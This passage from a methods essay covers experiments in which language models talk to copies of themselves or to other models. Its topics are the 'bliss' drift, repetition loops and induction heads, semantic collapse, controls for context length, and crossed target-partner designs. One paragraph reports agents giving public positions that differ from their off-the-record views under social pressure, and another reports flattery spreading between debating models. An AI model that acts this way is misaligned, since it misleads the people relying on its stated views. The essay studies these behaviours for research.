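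Bowman's account of a typical conversation suggests a fourth explanation, in which the copies run out of things to say. They reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the discussion, and then become blissful. On this view, a longer task should postpone the drift, and a way to end the conversation should prevent it. The seven-turn conversations fit this explanation well, and so do Mythos Preview's endless goodbyes. But when two copies bring up consciousness in their first messages, they have not yet run out of things to say, so something else must explain the choice of topic.

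Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, raised a good objection to the first explanation. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should keep getting more manic. Instead it calms down so much that Bowman has seen many empty turns followed by a single candle emoji.

Kyle Fish replied that simple extrapolation fails even earlier than that. A loop that amplified talk of consciousness should only make that talk deeper, but the real conversations pass through a series of "phase changes". Fish describes the puzzle fairly but doesn't solve it, and he and Bowman both say they don't know the cause.

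The toy model supports Collier's view. In its equations, warmth that starts low rises to its settling point and stays there, so at least one more trait must be involved to explain the decline. Brevity is an obvious candidate. Each goodbye prompts a slightly shorter one, until only an emoji or a blank message is left. In that case, warmth could climb because of a small bias and decline because the copies have nothing left to say. A researcher could check this by plotting emotional tone and message length separately. If the messages start to shrink at about the turn where the copies first try to say goodbye, the calm probably has more to do with ending a conversation than with spirituality.

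### How much depends on the setup

Fish had expected the bliss state to require a fair amount of steering, and was surprised when it appeared under prompts designed to lead the models as little as possible. Bowman tried to steer Claude towards the prophecies in the style of a computer terminal that were circulating online as "infinite backrooms". Bowman's prompts, which were based on the ones online, produced almost none of that behaviour, and the bliss state kept appearing. Even so, Bowman says that a prompt that steers the models towards another outcome will prevent the bliss state.

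An informal experiment from early 2026 suggests how far an opening message and a system prompt can change where a conversation ends up. The experimenter had a range of models each talk to a copy of itself for 30 turns, using a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant and five open-ended opening messages. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and then issue numbered revisions of them. When asked to talk about climbing, its copies began normally but ended up sending each other the same sentence about how gyms grade their routes.

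The experimenter then gave GPT-5.2 a long system prompt that banned frameworks, protocols, decision trees and the like. When the copies could choose their own subject, they still produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When the ban was combined with the climbing topic, they stayed on climbing in all three runs, but they sounded like engineers diagnosing a fault. Testing only one of these changes would not have shown accurately how persistent the habit was.

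The same experimenter ran self-play on checkpoints from different stages of training OLMo, an open model. At one early stage, all five conversations got stuck in word-for-word repetition. Near the end of a later stage, four of the five became short meditative exchanges about breathing and being present. This suggests that training can produce something like the bliss pattern in a model other than Claude, but five conversations per stage is a very small sample.

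A reader of the published transcripts found two problems. In the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations, the copies wrote from the start as if they were both AIs, although the stated system prompt didn't tell them so. The reader wondered whether the script had used another prompt that was disabled in the code. In the second case, one copy appeared to reveal that it was a human facilitator, just after a reply had begun with the marker that opens a human's turn. The model had probably slipped into continuing the transcript as a document, and the other copy then responded as if the claim were real. The apparent strange attractor may therefore have been a formatting error. The conversation was still going when it reached the 30-turn limit.

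### The minimum checks

The first check is to repeat each conversation with nothing changed except the random draws. Five repeats are enough to notice a behaviour that nearly always happens, but not to rule one out. If a behaviour occurs in 32% of conversations, as the bliss ending did for Claude Opus 4.1, the chance of missing it in five is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. More generally, if a researcher sees no cases in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

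1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 45% for five conversations and 1.5% for 200.

A researcher who runs 200 conversations from one opening message learns only about that opening. The same number is better spread over five opening messages and four system prompts, with ten repeats of each combination. The openings should include at least one concrete task and one dull subject. Some of the system prompts should mention that the partner is an AI and some should not, since that detail alone may lead the models to discuss consciousness. The researcher should report the rate for each combination, because an overall rate of 50% could mean that every combination produces the behaviour half the time or that half of them always produce it.

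The copies also need a way to stop. The researcher can tell both of them to write an agreed word when they want to finish, have the script end the conversation when the word appears, and record which copy stopped and when. A matching set of conversations should run to the full length without that option. If the drift appears only in the second set, the researcher should state that the models could not end the conversation.

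In this control, telling a model that it may leave also suggests leaving, so a short conversation doesn't prove that the model had nothing more to say. The conversation may also end before a slow drift appears. The researcher should therefore compare the two sets at the same turn, before most of the copies have left, as well as at the end. The control also can't show why conversations end early. Fish says there are several possible explanations, one being that the models don't "want" to go as far as bliss and do so only because the conversation keeps going.

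Finally, the researcher should publish the full transcripts with the exact system prompts, the script and the model versions. Anthropic's average of 15 spirals is misleading without the maximum beside it, and a summary table would not have revealed the stray marker in the Claude Opus 4.5 conversation. It helps to publish the raw text that each copy received as well as a tidy version of the dialogue, which can hide swapped labels or a missing system prompt.

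## Separating conversation from the effects of long text

A model's earlier text affects what it writes next whether or not anyone replies, and a model writing alone can also get stuck repeating itself. So when two copies of a model end up trading single emoji, a researcher has to find out how much of that drift would have happened without a conversation before attributing it to the copies' influence on each other.

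### How a model degenerates by itself

The simplest form of degeneration is a loop. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) repeatedly pasted the same sentence into a model's context and measured the probability of the next copy. Each copy made another one more likely. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports the same effect even for strings of random tokens, whose probability rose from almost zero to almost one. The effect is strongest when the model always picks the most likely token. Random sampling weakens it, according to *Penalty Decoding* (2023).

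Induction heads explain part of this. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes the pattern as [A][B]…[A], which the head helps complete with [B].

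The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence ABCAB, which should continue with C. The earlier head copies information about the first B into the position of the first C. At the second B, the induction head finds that information and raises the probability of C. Once the model writes C, the text contains "BC" twice, so the induction head has two examples to use at the next B.

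Induction heads do not account for all repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind that appears early in training without this circuit, when attention collapses onto tokens such as line breaks. Researchers still disagree about how much repetition comes from repetitive training data, as *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) explains.

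Earlier text can make a model's replies worse even without a feedback loop. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates that assistants relied too heavily on their own past replies in about 14% of the turns in a sample of real conversations. In one conversation, the user moved a story to a new location and the model confused it with the old one. A model also makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that this effect stops when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

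Finally, instructions at the start of a long text can lose weight. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, s, and divides its attention according to the scores. The share that goes to a token with score s* is

share = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Every new token adds to the denominator, but Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, points out that some add far more than others. To take invented numbers, let e^(s*) be 100 for an instruction. A thousand irrelevant tokens that add 0.01 each leave it with 100/110, or 91% of the attention. Twenty closely related tokens that add 10 each leave it with 100/300, or 33%.

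*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) reports such a decline in LLaMA2-chat-70B's attention to its system prompt, in conversations where the model also drifted from its instructions. The decline may have caused the drift, but the two could also have grown together without one causing the other.

### The semantic collapse study

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, looked for degeneration in groups of three agents with no set task. All three ran on the same model and were told "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." In each round the agents wrote in random order, up to 200 tokens at a time. If a separate model judged that a message addressed the other agents, each of them wrote a reaction. The agents read the most recent rounds and some retrieved excerpts from earlier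 ones, but not the whole transcript.

The researchers ran five models three times each for 1,000 rounds. They turned every ten rounds of text into an embedding, eₜ, and tracked four main quantities:

- vocabulary, the number of different words so far
- distance from the start, 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)
- distance from the previous ten rounds, 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)
- distance between separate runs of the same model at the same point

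The agents kept using new words while producing similar content. The distance from the start rose early and then levelled off, and the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 from the first ten.

A constant distance from the start doesn't prove that a conversation has narrowed, since it could keep moving around at that distance. Two other results are better evidence of narrowing. A diversity score that doesn't depend on the start fell slightly, from 0.716 in the first third of the messages to 0.696 in the last third. The drop was larger in a topic model based on word counts, from the equivalent of 2.4 topics per ten rounds to 1.6.

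For a human comparison, Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had groups of agents discuss the same questions. They cut 20,000 tokens of each discussion into 200-token windows and compared each window with the first. The average distance was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. Adjusting for the larger number of people in the Reddit threads reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.126. But many Reddit comments answer the original question or belong to separate exchanges, so putting them in order of posting makes the human text look more wide-ranging than a conversation among three people would be. The 0.192 can't be compared with either figure because it comes from much longer stretches of text.

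The researchers then tried 13 interventions, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), the length limit and the prompts, and they changed the memory in two ways. They mixed models, used "uncensored" ones, varied the number of agents, switched to other simulation software and injected unrelated text. They also penalized repetition as the models generated text, trained a model for diversity, and altered a model's activations to make it less sycophantic.

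None of these reliably restored diverse, coherent conversation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 as the text became incoherent. Training for diversity made separate runs differ more, because each run repeated different nonsense. The sycophancy intervention cut a measure of agreement by 58% without stopping the convergence, so excessive agreeableness is probably not the main cause.

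To look for a mechanism, Kong and colleagues fed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined its induction heads. They found 759 places where a token already had a usual continuation in the text. The model ranked that continuation first 61% of the time, and the more the heads attended to it, the more strongly the model favoured it. These results fit the idea of a self-reinforcing loop, but they are correlational, so switching the heads off during a conversation would be a stronger test.

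### One agent alone

Kong and colleagues' single-agent condition is the most useful one for separating conversation from the effects of long text. They removed the other agents from the prompt, kept the memory, and let one model write for 200 rounds. Its distance from the start also rose early and then more slowly. So a curve that levels off, like the one Dongre and colleagues fitted to their simulated customers, is not by itself evidence that speakers influence each other.

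The other agents may still have made a difference by bringing in new words and directions. The lone agent's vocabulary stayed small, whereas the groups' kept growing. Separate monologues by Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna were also significantly more alike than separate group conversations by the same models. But the groups had more text in which to use new words, because the comparison matched rounds rather than tokens. A lone agent writes one message per round, while three agents write three and then react to one another. Only a comparison at equal token counts could show how much of the difference came from the other agents.

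### How strong are the null results?

With three runs per model and condition, the study could easily miss a real effect. For GPT-4-mini, the lone agent's average distance from the start was 0.004 below the group's, with a standard error of 0.038. The data are therefore compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.08 below to 0.07 above the group's average, which was only about 0.11.

Some of the interventions without a significant effect may also have worked. A prompt that banned repetition raised the distance from the start by 0.02 to 0.09 in all four models that received it, but the increase was not significant in any single model. Moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, another framework for running agents, raised the distance by 0.20 from a baseline of about 0.17, but even this larger increase was not significant (p = 0.06). The study supports the narrower conclusion that no intervention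 worked consistently enough to be detected in samples this small.

The 200-token limit probably didn't cause the plateau. When Kong and colleagues raised it to 1,500 tokens, the distance from the start didn't change significantly, and separate runs of three of the four models became more alike.

The lack of a task is a bigger problem. Phi-4's text was full of words like "clarity", "guidance", "feedback" and "engagement", which suggests that the agents never found a subject to move away from. Kong and colleagues also tried prompts about history and research brainstorming, with no consistent improvement. However, a good discussion of one subject should stay fairly close to where it began, and the distance measure can't distinguish such a discussion from one that has stagnated.

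The embedding distances agreed reasonably well with similarity ratings from two other models. These models rated 200 pairs of excerpts without seeing the distances, and their ratings fell as distance rose (correlations of −0.86 and −0.72). However, the pairs mixed text from all five models, so part of that agreement may reflect differences between models rather than movement within a conversation.

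### Two base models and a 50-token limit

Maiti et al. found more obvious loops in a simpler setup. They connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which have no chat training. Of 50 seed sentences, 35 led to repetition within 25 turns. One conversation began with train stations at night and ended in a list of errands, each starting "I like to go to the local".

Each model read only the other's latest output, so the context never grew and its length can't explain the loops. But an induction head can still copy from a 50-token message that already repeats itself. Base models continue a text instead of answering it, and the token limit cut sentences short, so the exchange was more like joint work on one document than a conversation.

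The study had no single-model control. A researcher could add one by letting each model continue its own last 50 tokens for the same number of steps. If the models looped about as often alone as in conversation, a second model would not be needed to explain the loops.

### Counting turns and counting tokens

The number of turns is a poor measure of how much text a model has to read. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, found no meaningful relationship between turn count and performance, and notes that the length of a turn is arbitrary. To separate the two, a researcher can vary both:

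| | 100 tokens per message | 400 tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 messages | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| 40 messages | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |

If the maths tutor's praise rises equally in the two 4,000-token conversations, the amount of text predicts the rise better than the number of turns does. If it instead rises equally in the two 40-message conversations, the number of turns is the better predictor.

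Another way to separate the two effects is to put the same content into one message. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) joined three coding requests into a single prompt. Models did worse than on a short single request, but much better than when the requests arrived over several turns. Length therefore explained only part of the drop. The rest appeared only when the requests were split across turns, which also put the model's own earlier code into the context.

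### A monologue of equal length

In this control, the researcher gives the target the same system prompt and subject but no partner, and lets it write until its context has as many tokens as the conversation had. The researcher then compares the two texts at equal token counts. If the target drifts similarly in both, it doesn't need a partner to drift.

A chat model normally stops after each reply, so the script has to send something to keep it going. A fixed message such as "Continue." can't react to the target, but it is still a repeated instruction. The monologue also contains more of the target's own writing than a conversation of the same length. In a 4,000-token conversation, the target may have written only 2,000 tokens, so it helps to check the monologue at both 2,000 and 4,000 tokens.

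Removing the partner also changes the genre, which can make the comparison meaningless. For example, a model acting as a maths tutor has no student to praise when it writes alone. To study behaviour that needs a listener, the researcher can ask the target to write a whole tutoring dialogue, including the student's lines. This keeps the genre and removes the second model, but the student's lines will reflect the target's idea of how a student talks.

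### Neutral filler of equal token count

A researcher can use filler to test whether length matters when the text has nothing to do with the conversation. The researcher takes the student's message from turn 15 and has the tutor answer it many times in each of three contexts: with no history, with unrelated text as long as the real history, and with the real history. The difference between replies in the first two contexts estimates the effect of length, and the difference between replies in the last two estimates the effect of what the speakers wrote.

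The effect of long text depends on the filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) filled contexts with spaces, or hid the extra tokens from the model's attention while still counting their positions. Performance fell in both cases. Liu repeated the hiding experiment on a task where a small model had to retrieve a number from up to 32,000 tokens of text. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was about 50% with hidden filler but 96–99% when the model could see the same filler. Statements that resembled the answer reduced accuracy to 11–21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

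Hidden tokens and blank space therefore seem to cause problems of their own, and ordinary, unrelated prose is a better filler. Liu tested retrieval only in models of up to 3 billion parameters, so a researcher should still check that the filler doesn't alter the behaviour under study. For example, a cheerful travel article could make the tutor more cheerful.

A variant of this control replaces only the target's own replies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, changed every earlier assistant reply to "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.068 when they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original, so the shorter context was not the reason for the improvement.

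The effect varied widely around the average. In the full set of 2,973 conversations, replacing the replies helped with tasks that required calling software functions (+0.223) but hurt coding (−0.133), presumably because the model needed its earlier code. Induction heads copy the kind of repetition found in a page of "Acknowledged", and Li and colleagues themselves note that the filler is highly regular. Using varied short acknowledgements, or replies from an unrelated conversation, would avoid that problem but could introduce a tone of their own.

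### A context reset with a summary

A reset tests whether drift depends on the accumulated text. After turn ten, the script continues the conversation in a new context that contains only the original system prompt and a short summary of the facts so far. If the tutor's praise drops to its opening level and then climbs again, the accumulated text was probably keeping it high.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related intervention in which Gemma 3 12B worked through a long series of simple steps with only the most recent turns kept in its context. The fewer turns were kept, the longer the model stayed accurate, because it saw fewer of its own mistakes. The method suited that task because the model didn't need the older turns.

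In a closed loop, the researcher must also choose whose context to reset. If only the tutor is reset, a student that is still gushing can bring back the effusive tone with its next message. The researcher should therefore reset the tutor, the student, both and neither in separate runs, keeping the role labels correct each time. If the praise returns only when the student keeps its history, that suggests the student's messages are causing it.

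The summary can carry drift across the reset. If the tutor writes it, it might describe "a wonderful session with a brilliant student", so it is safer to use a fixed template that lists the topic, the problems solved and the current question. A reset also shortens the context and removes details that the tutor may need. To check for the effect of length, the researcher can add neutral filler after the summary until the new context is as long as the old one.

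### A late reminder of the instructions

If early instructions have lost influence, repeating them near the end should reduce the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. A model played a student with ADHD who told a friend about the school day, and four judge models rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Repeating the full persona reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, while a two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt reduced it by 22–27%.

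Their delivery method is worth copying. The script showed the reminder only to the model playing the student, and only for its next reply, so it didn't stay in the transcript. But the reminders followed a fixed schedule, and only three of the student's 14 replies came directly after one. Fading instructions could therefore still be the main cause of the remaining drift.

Leins and colleagues got a much larger reduction, 87%, when another model monitored the conversation and wrote instructions about the symptoms that had become too strong or too weak. This helps keep a simulated student in character, but it is weaker evidence about fading instructions because the corrections contained information that the original prompt did not.

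A successful reminder doesn't show why the tutor was overpraising. Telling it to go easy on praise could work whether the original instruction had lost influence or the student's gratitude had outweighed it. The reminder also interrupts the conversation and adds a recent command, so the researcher should compare it with an equally long message about something else, placed at the same point. If a reminder of the maths syllabus reduces the praise just as much, the interruption is the likelier explanation.

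## Changing the partner

If the tutor praises the student more in conversation than in a monologue of equal length, the student's messages probably affect the praise. To find out how much this effect depends on the particular student, the researcher can run the same tutor with a different student. A crossed design pairs every target with every partner and runs each pair in both speaking orders.

### Two targets and two partners

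Suppose the researcher pairs each of two tutors with each of two simulated students and averages the last turn's praise scores over many runs. The numbers are invented.

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Target B | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Switching from simulator 2 to simulator 1 raises the average score from 0.275 to 0.575, so the partner effect is 0.30. Target A averages 0.45 and target B 0.40, so the target effect is 0.05. The pair effect is 0 because the switch raises both targets' scores by the same amount, A's from 0.30 to 0.60 and B's from 0.25 to 0.55.

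A praises slightly more than B with either simulated student, but two labs that each ran only one combination could easily conclude the opposite. If one lab tested A with simulator 2 and the other tested B with simulator 1, they would get 0.30 and 0.55, and B would look more flattering. The same mistake is possible in tests of customer-service agents if the simulated customer changes along with the agent.

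Now suppose B scores 0.55 with both simulators. It praises less than A with simulator 1 and much more than A with simulator 2, so which tutor praises more depends on the simulator.

A pair effect can arise without any special affinity between two models. In the toy model, replacing a partner that imitates strongly with one that imitates weakly lowers the imitator's score by 0.77 and the warm target's by 0.07, because the imitator depends more on its partner's replies.

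Speaking order also needs to be varied because the first speaker can set the tone. If A always opens, any effect of opening will look like an effect of A. Running both orders doubles the four combinations to eight, and averaging over the orders removes the problem. In a debate, the models should also switch sides. A tutor and a student can't switch roles without changing the research question, so the researcher can only vary who writes first.

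### From two models to many

Psychologists use the Social Relations Model to analyze groups in which each person meets several others. Gin, Sim and colleagues (2019), in *A Dyadic IRT Model*, explain it with physical attraction. How attracted one person is to another depends on how attractive the first person finds people in general, how attractive people in general find the second, and something particular to the two of them. For conversations between models, the equation is

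yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

where y is the score of target i with partner j in run r, and μ is the overall average. The target effect is a (psychologists call it the actor effect), the partner effect is b, the pair effect is g (their relationship effect), and e is the noise in a single run. The variances of a, b and g measure how much targets, partners and pairs differ. Dividing each variance by the sum of the three gives its share.

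In *Tutorial*, Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019) apply a version of this to 33 employees who named the colleagues they went to for advice. The employees differed more in how often others named them (variance 1.03) than in how many colleagues they named (0.33). About 43% of the variation was specific to the pair, but that figure includes random error because each employee answered only once about each colleague.

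With language models, the researcher can simply run each pair again. If each pair has R runs, the variance that remains between the pair averages, after removing target and partner effects, is

σ²(pair) + σ²(noise) / R

With only one run per pair, a researcher can't separate pair effects from noise between runs. Suppose there are ten runs per pair, scores within a pair have a variance of 0.010, and the variance between pair averages is 0.003. Noise accounts for 0.010/10 = 0.001 of the variance between averages, which leaves 0.002 for real pair effects. With a single run per pair, the researcher would have seen a variance of about 0.012 and might have attributed all of it to pair effects.

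The equation also allows a and b to be correlated. Their correlation shows whether models that do something often also bring it out in others. Estimating it requires each model to appear as both target and partner. Koster and colleagues point out that the correlation can't be estimated when speakers have fixed roles, as tutors and simulated students do.

Seven models form 21 pairs. With 20 topics, both speaking orders and five runs of each, that makes 4,200 conversations. Seven models are still too few to estimate the variances well, and they aren't a random sample from a population of models. The effects of the named models are therefore usually more informative than the shares of variance. Gin and colleagues extend the equation to larger groups, which could help in studying influence in agent networks.

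### Who replies to whom

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real grid that can be analyzed this way. The study used four versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differ only in post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. One version replied to a forum post, and a second version then replied to both. The researchers used 100,000 posts for each combination and measured how often the last paragraph of the second reply contained a hedge, a phrase that softens a claim.

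| Second speaker (target) | After Meta's version | After Tülu DPO | After Tülu RLVR | After R1-Distill | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.373 |
| Tülu DPO | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.233 |
| Tülu RLVR | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.238 |
| R1-Distill | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.215 |
| Mean | 0.293 | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.290 | 0.264 |

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that R1-Distill hedges in 34% of its replies to another R1-Distill but only 16% of those to a Tülu version. They conclude that the partner's training changes the target's behaviour. However, the means in the bottom row differ by only about 6 points, so most of the 18-point difference is not a general partner effect. Adding R1-Distill's effects as target (−4.9 points) and as partner (+2.6 points) to the overall mean predicts a hedging rate of 24% when it talks to another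 R1-Distill, and the remaining 10 points are a pair effect.

Across all 16 cells, targets account for 66% of the variation, partners for 12% and pairs for 22%. Noise can't explain the pair share, because with 100,000 posts the standard error of each cell is below 0.002. For three of the four versions, the rate after a copy of themselves is within about 0.01 of what the means predict. The fourth version's rate is far from that prediction, which is a good reason not to treat self-play as a neutral baseline.

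The first speaker wrote its reply before the target wrote anything, so the target can't have influenced it. That makes the cause easier to identify than in a long conversation, but it also means the grid can't show what would happen in a closed loop. The hedge detector is only moderately trustworthy here, since its agreement with a judge model on these replies was just fair (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the training method, the data or formatting habits caused the difference. But the difference was larger than any gap in hedging between the four model families they compared, so taking one partner from each company doesn't guarantee a varied set.

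Some studies compare many models but never pair different models with each other. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologists' work on pairs but uses the same model for both speakers. The study gave one agent a social reason to agree with the other, such as a risk to its career, and compared its public position with one it gave off the record at the same point. In the condition based on past events, the two positions differed in 92% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. But each model was talking to a copy of itself, so part of that gap may come from how hard the other agent pushed. Having one model play the other agent in every run would remove this explanation.

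### Seven models in debate

Ko and Geiping come close to a fully crossed design with long conversations. Their mixed-play debates involved Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Nemotron and Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano met only GPT-4o mini, but the other six models all met one another. Only Grok and Qwen are listed in both orders, presumably with their positions exchanged, and the results were similar.

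Each model also debated a copy of itself, and the embedding of its last reply served as its reference point. Ko and Geiping checked these reference points by replacing the supporter and opponent roles with neutral instructions, repeating selected runs with three random seeds, and trying a second embedding program. The models still ended up in characteristic regions. Their paths start together and then separate, but the common start probably just reflects the shared opening message, since six of the eight models run in self-play have exactly the same spread at turn one.

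For one topic, let sA and sB be the self-play endpoints of models A and B. Let mA and mB be their endpoints after a debate with each other. Then

pull on A = (mA − sA) · (sB − sA) / |sB − sA|²

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A

contraction = 1 − |mA − mB| / |sA − sB|

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and the vertical bars mean length. The pull measures how far A moved along the straight line from its self-play endpoint to B's. A pull of 0 means A made no progress along the line, 0.5 means it got halfway, and 1 means it got as far along as B's endpoint. Off-axis drift is A's distance from the line, as a fraction of the line's length. Contraction measures how much closer together the two models end up than in self-play.

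Contraction averaged 23.6% and ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok with Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart than they started. Average pull ranged from 0.266 on Claude Haiku to 0.665 on GPT-4.1 nano. Ko and Geiping therefore describe Haiku as resistant and nano as malleable. But nano had only one partner, so its figure could equally reflect something about GPT-4o mini. Off-axis drift was near 0.8 for every model, so the models typically ended up well away from the line.

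Haiku dominated Nemotron by 0.538, GPT-4o mini by 0.507 and Gemini Flash by 0.484. Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominated every partner, but its lead over Qwen was only 0.042, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

In the judge's scores, some of this movement was in how much the models commented on the conversation itself and how much they flattered. Haiku comments on the conversation more than any other model, and its partners scored an average of 0.15 higher on this than in self-play, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about banning cell phones, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement. Gemini Flash Lite called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began examining the conversation too. Flattery spread to partners of Gemini Flash Lite, which scored 0.12 higher on it than in self-play, while partners of Haiku flattered slightly less.

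### How much pull can noise produce?

Ko and Geiping report that each model's endpoints are separate from those of its nearest rival, because a separation score exceeded 1 for every model. They calculate it by dividing the average squared distance between A's and B's endpoints by the spread of A's endpoints around their own centre. If WA and WB are the two spreads and D is the distance between the centres, the score works out as

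(D² + WA + WB) / WA

This is always at least 1, and two models with identical regions would score 2, so the result doesn't show that the regions are separate. The silhouette score is better evidence. It compares each endpoint's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.066 for endpoints grouped by model and −0.032 for endpoints grouped by topic, so the grouping by model is weak, though statistically significant.

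The pull formula has a related problem, because sA appears in both factors of the numerator. Suppose that B has no influence at all, so that mA is just another draw from A's self-play endpoints. Write e, f and g for the random errors in sA, mA and sB, and let D now be the step from A's true centre to B's. The numerator becomes

(f − e) · (D + g − e)

The errors are independent and average zero, so every product of two different terms averages out. Only e · e remains, and its average is A's run-to-run variance, VA. The average of the denominator is |D|² + VA + VB, so the pull that appears without any influence is roughly

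VA / (|D|² + VA + VB)

This is always positive. Geometrically, chance moves A's recorded self-play endpoint off to one side. From there, A's usual region and B's endpoint lie in partly the same direction, so a reply that merely returns to A's usual region counts as a step towards B. (In one dimension the division can reverse the effect, but these endpoints have 384.)

The effect is larger for a noisier model. With |D|² = 1, VA = 0.5 and VB = 0.1, the false pull is 0.31 on A and 0.06 on B. B then appears to dominate A by 0.25, although neither has influenced the other.

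In their appendices, Ko and Geiping correct only the off-axis drift for ordinary variation. They replace A's mixed-play endpoint with one of A's self-play endpoints from another topic and measure the drift again. This gives 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates, so most of the drift is just the usual difference between topics. They don't correct the pull in this way. Their confidence intervals come from resampling topics or endpoints, which can't remove an error that occurs in all of them.

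Their published figures give a rough upper bound on the false pull. In the worst case, all the spread between a model's endpoints on different topics is noise, and the false pull is WA / (D² + WA + WB), which equals 1 divided by the separation score.

| Model | Average pull | Spread of self-play endpoints | Most that noise could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 | 0.55 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
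| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.072 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.138 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.43 |

The last column is deliberately pessimistic. It uses the nearest rival, and some of the spread must come from real differences between topics. Even so, only GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini Flash exceed the ceiling, so noise alone could explain the published figures for the other five. The two models with the highest pull also have the largest spreads, as we would expect from noise.

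The evidence for Claude Haiku's dominance is much stronger. Haiku's endpoints are more spread out than those of GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, so noise should have made Haiku look more malleable than either model. Nemotron's spread is a little larger than Haiku's, but that difference could explain only about 0.11 of the 0.538.

### A placebo for the pull

To measure the false pull directly, a researcher can run A against itself again on each topic and put the new endpoint into the formula in place of mA. B took no part in these runs, so any pull that appears is noise, and the researcher can subtract it from the pull measured with B. The new endpoint must come from a new conversation because two speakers in the same conversation share much of its randomness.

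A second self-play run of B as well makes it possible to avoid the problem altogether. With s′A and s′B for the endpoints of the extra runs,

corrected pull = (mA − s′A) · (sB − sA) / [(s′B − s′A) · (sB − sA)]

No endpoint is now multiplied by itself, so the numerator averages zero when B has no influence. The researcher should average the numerator and denominator over all topics before dividing, since the denominator can be close to zero on a single topic.

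Contraction needs a different placebo because mA and mB are replies from the same conversation, while sA and sB come from separate ones. Two speakers who both end up discussing school buses will be close in embedding space even if neither has adopted the other's habits. To test for this, the researcher can compare A's endpoint from one run with B's endpoint from another run of the same pair and topic. If the contraction disappears, it came from a shared subject rather than a shared style.

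Two of Ko and Geiping's own checks are also reasons for caution about the exact numbers. When they measured influence by how much closer a partner came in plain distance, instead of by its progress along the line, the average fell from 0.362 to 0.124. When they averaged endpoints over topics first, contraction rose to 44.0% and the direction of dominance changed in 7 of 17 pairings. They prefer the topic-by-topic version because averaging first exaggerates contraction. But averaging also reduces the noise that biases the pull, so the choice is less clear for dominance.

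### Self-play as the baseline

Even without noise, self-play is a difficult baseline for the pull because it is itself a closed loop. In the toy model, the imitator and the warm target reach the same endpoint in self-play, so the distance between those endpoints is zero and the pull can't be calculated.

A model can also move away from its self-play endpoint just because its copy is no longer there. Suppose a model becomes ecstatic with a copy of itself and stays calm with anyone else. Paired with a calm partner, it will end up nearer to that partner's endpoint, and the formula will count this as attraction, even though the partner may have done nothing except not join in.

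A third model helps to separate these explanations, and in a crossed design the data already exist. Take A's endpoint from its debate with C, and measure how far it lies along the line from A to B. If A moves as far towards B when it talks to C, the movement is not due to B in particular. Subtracting one pull from the other gives

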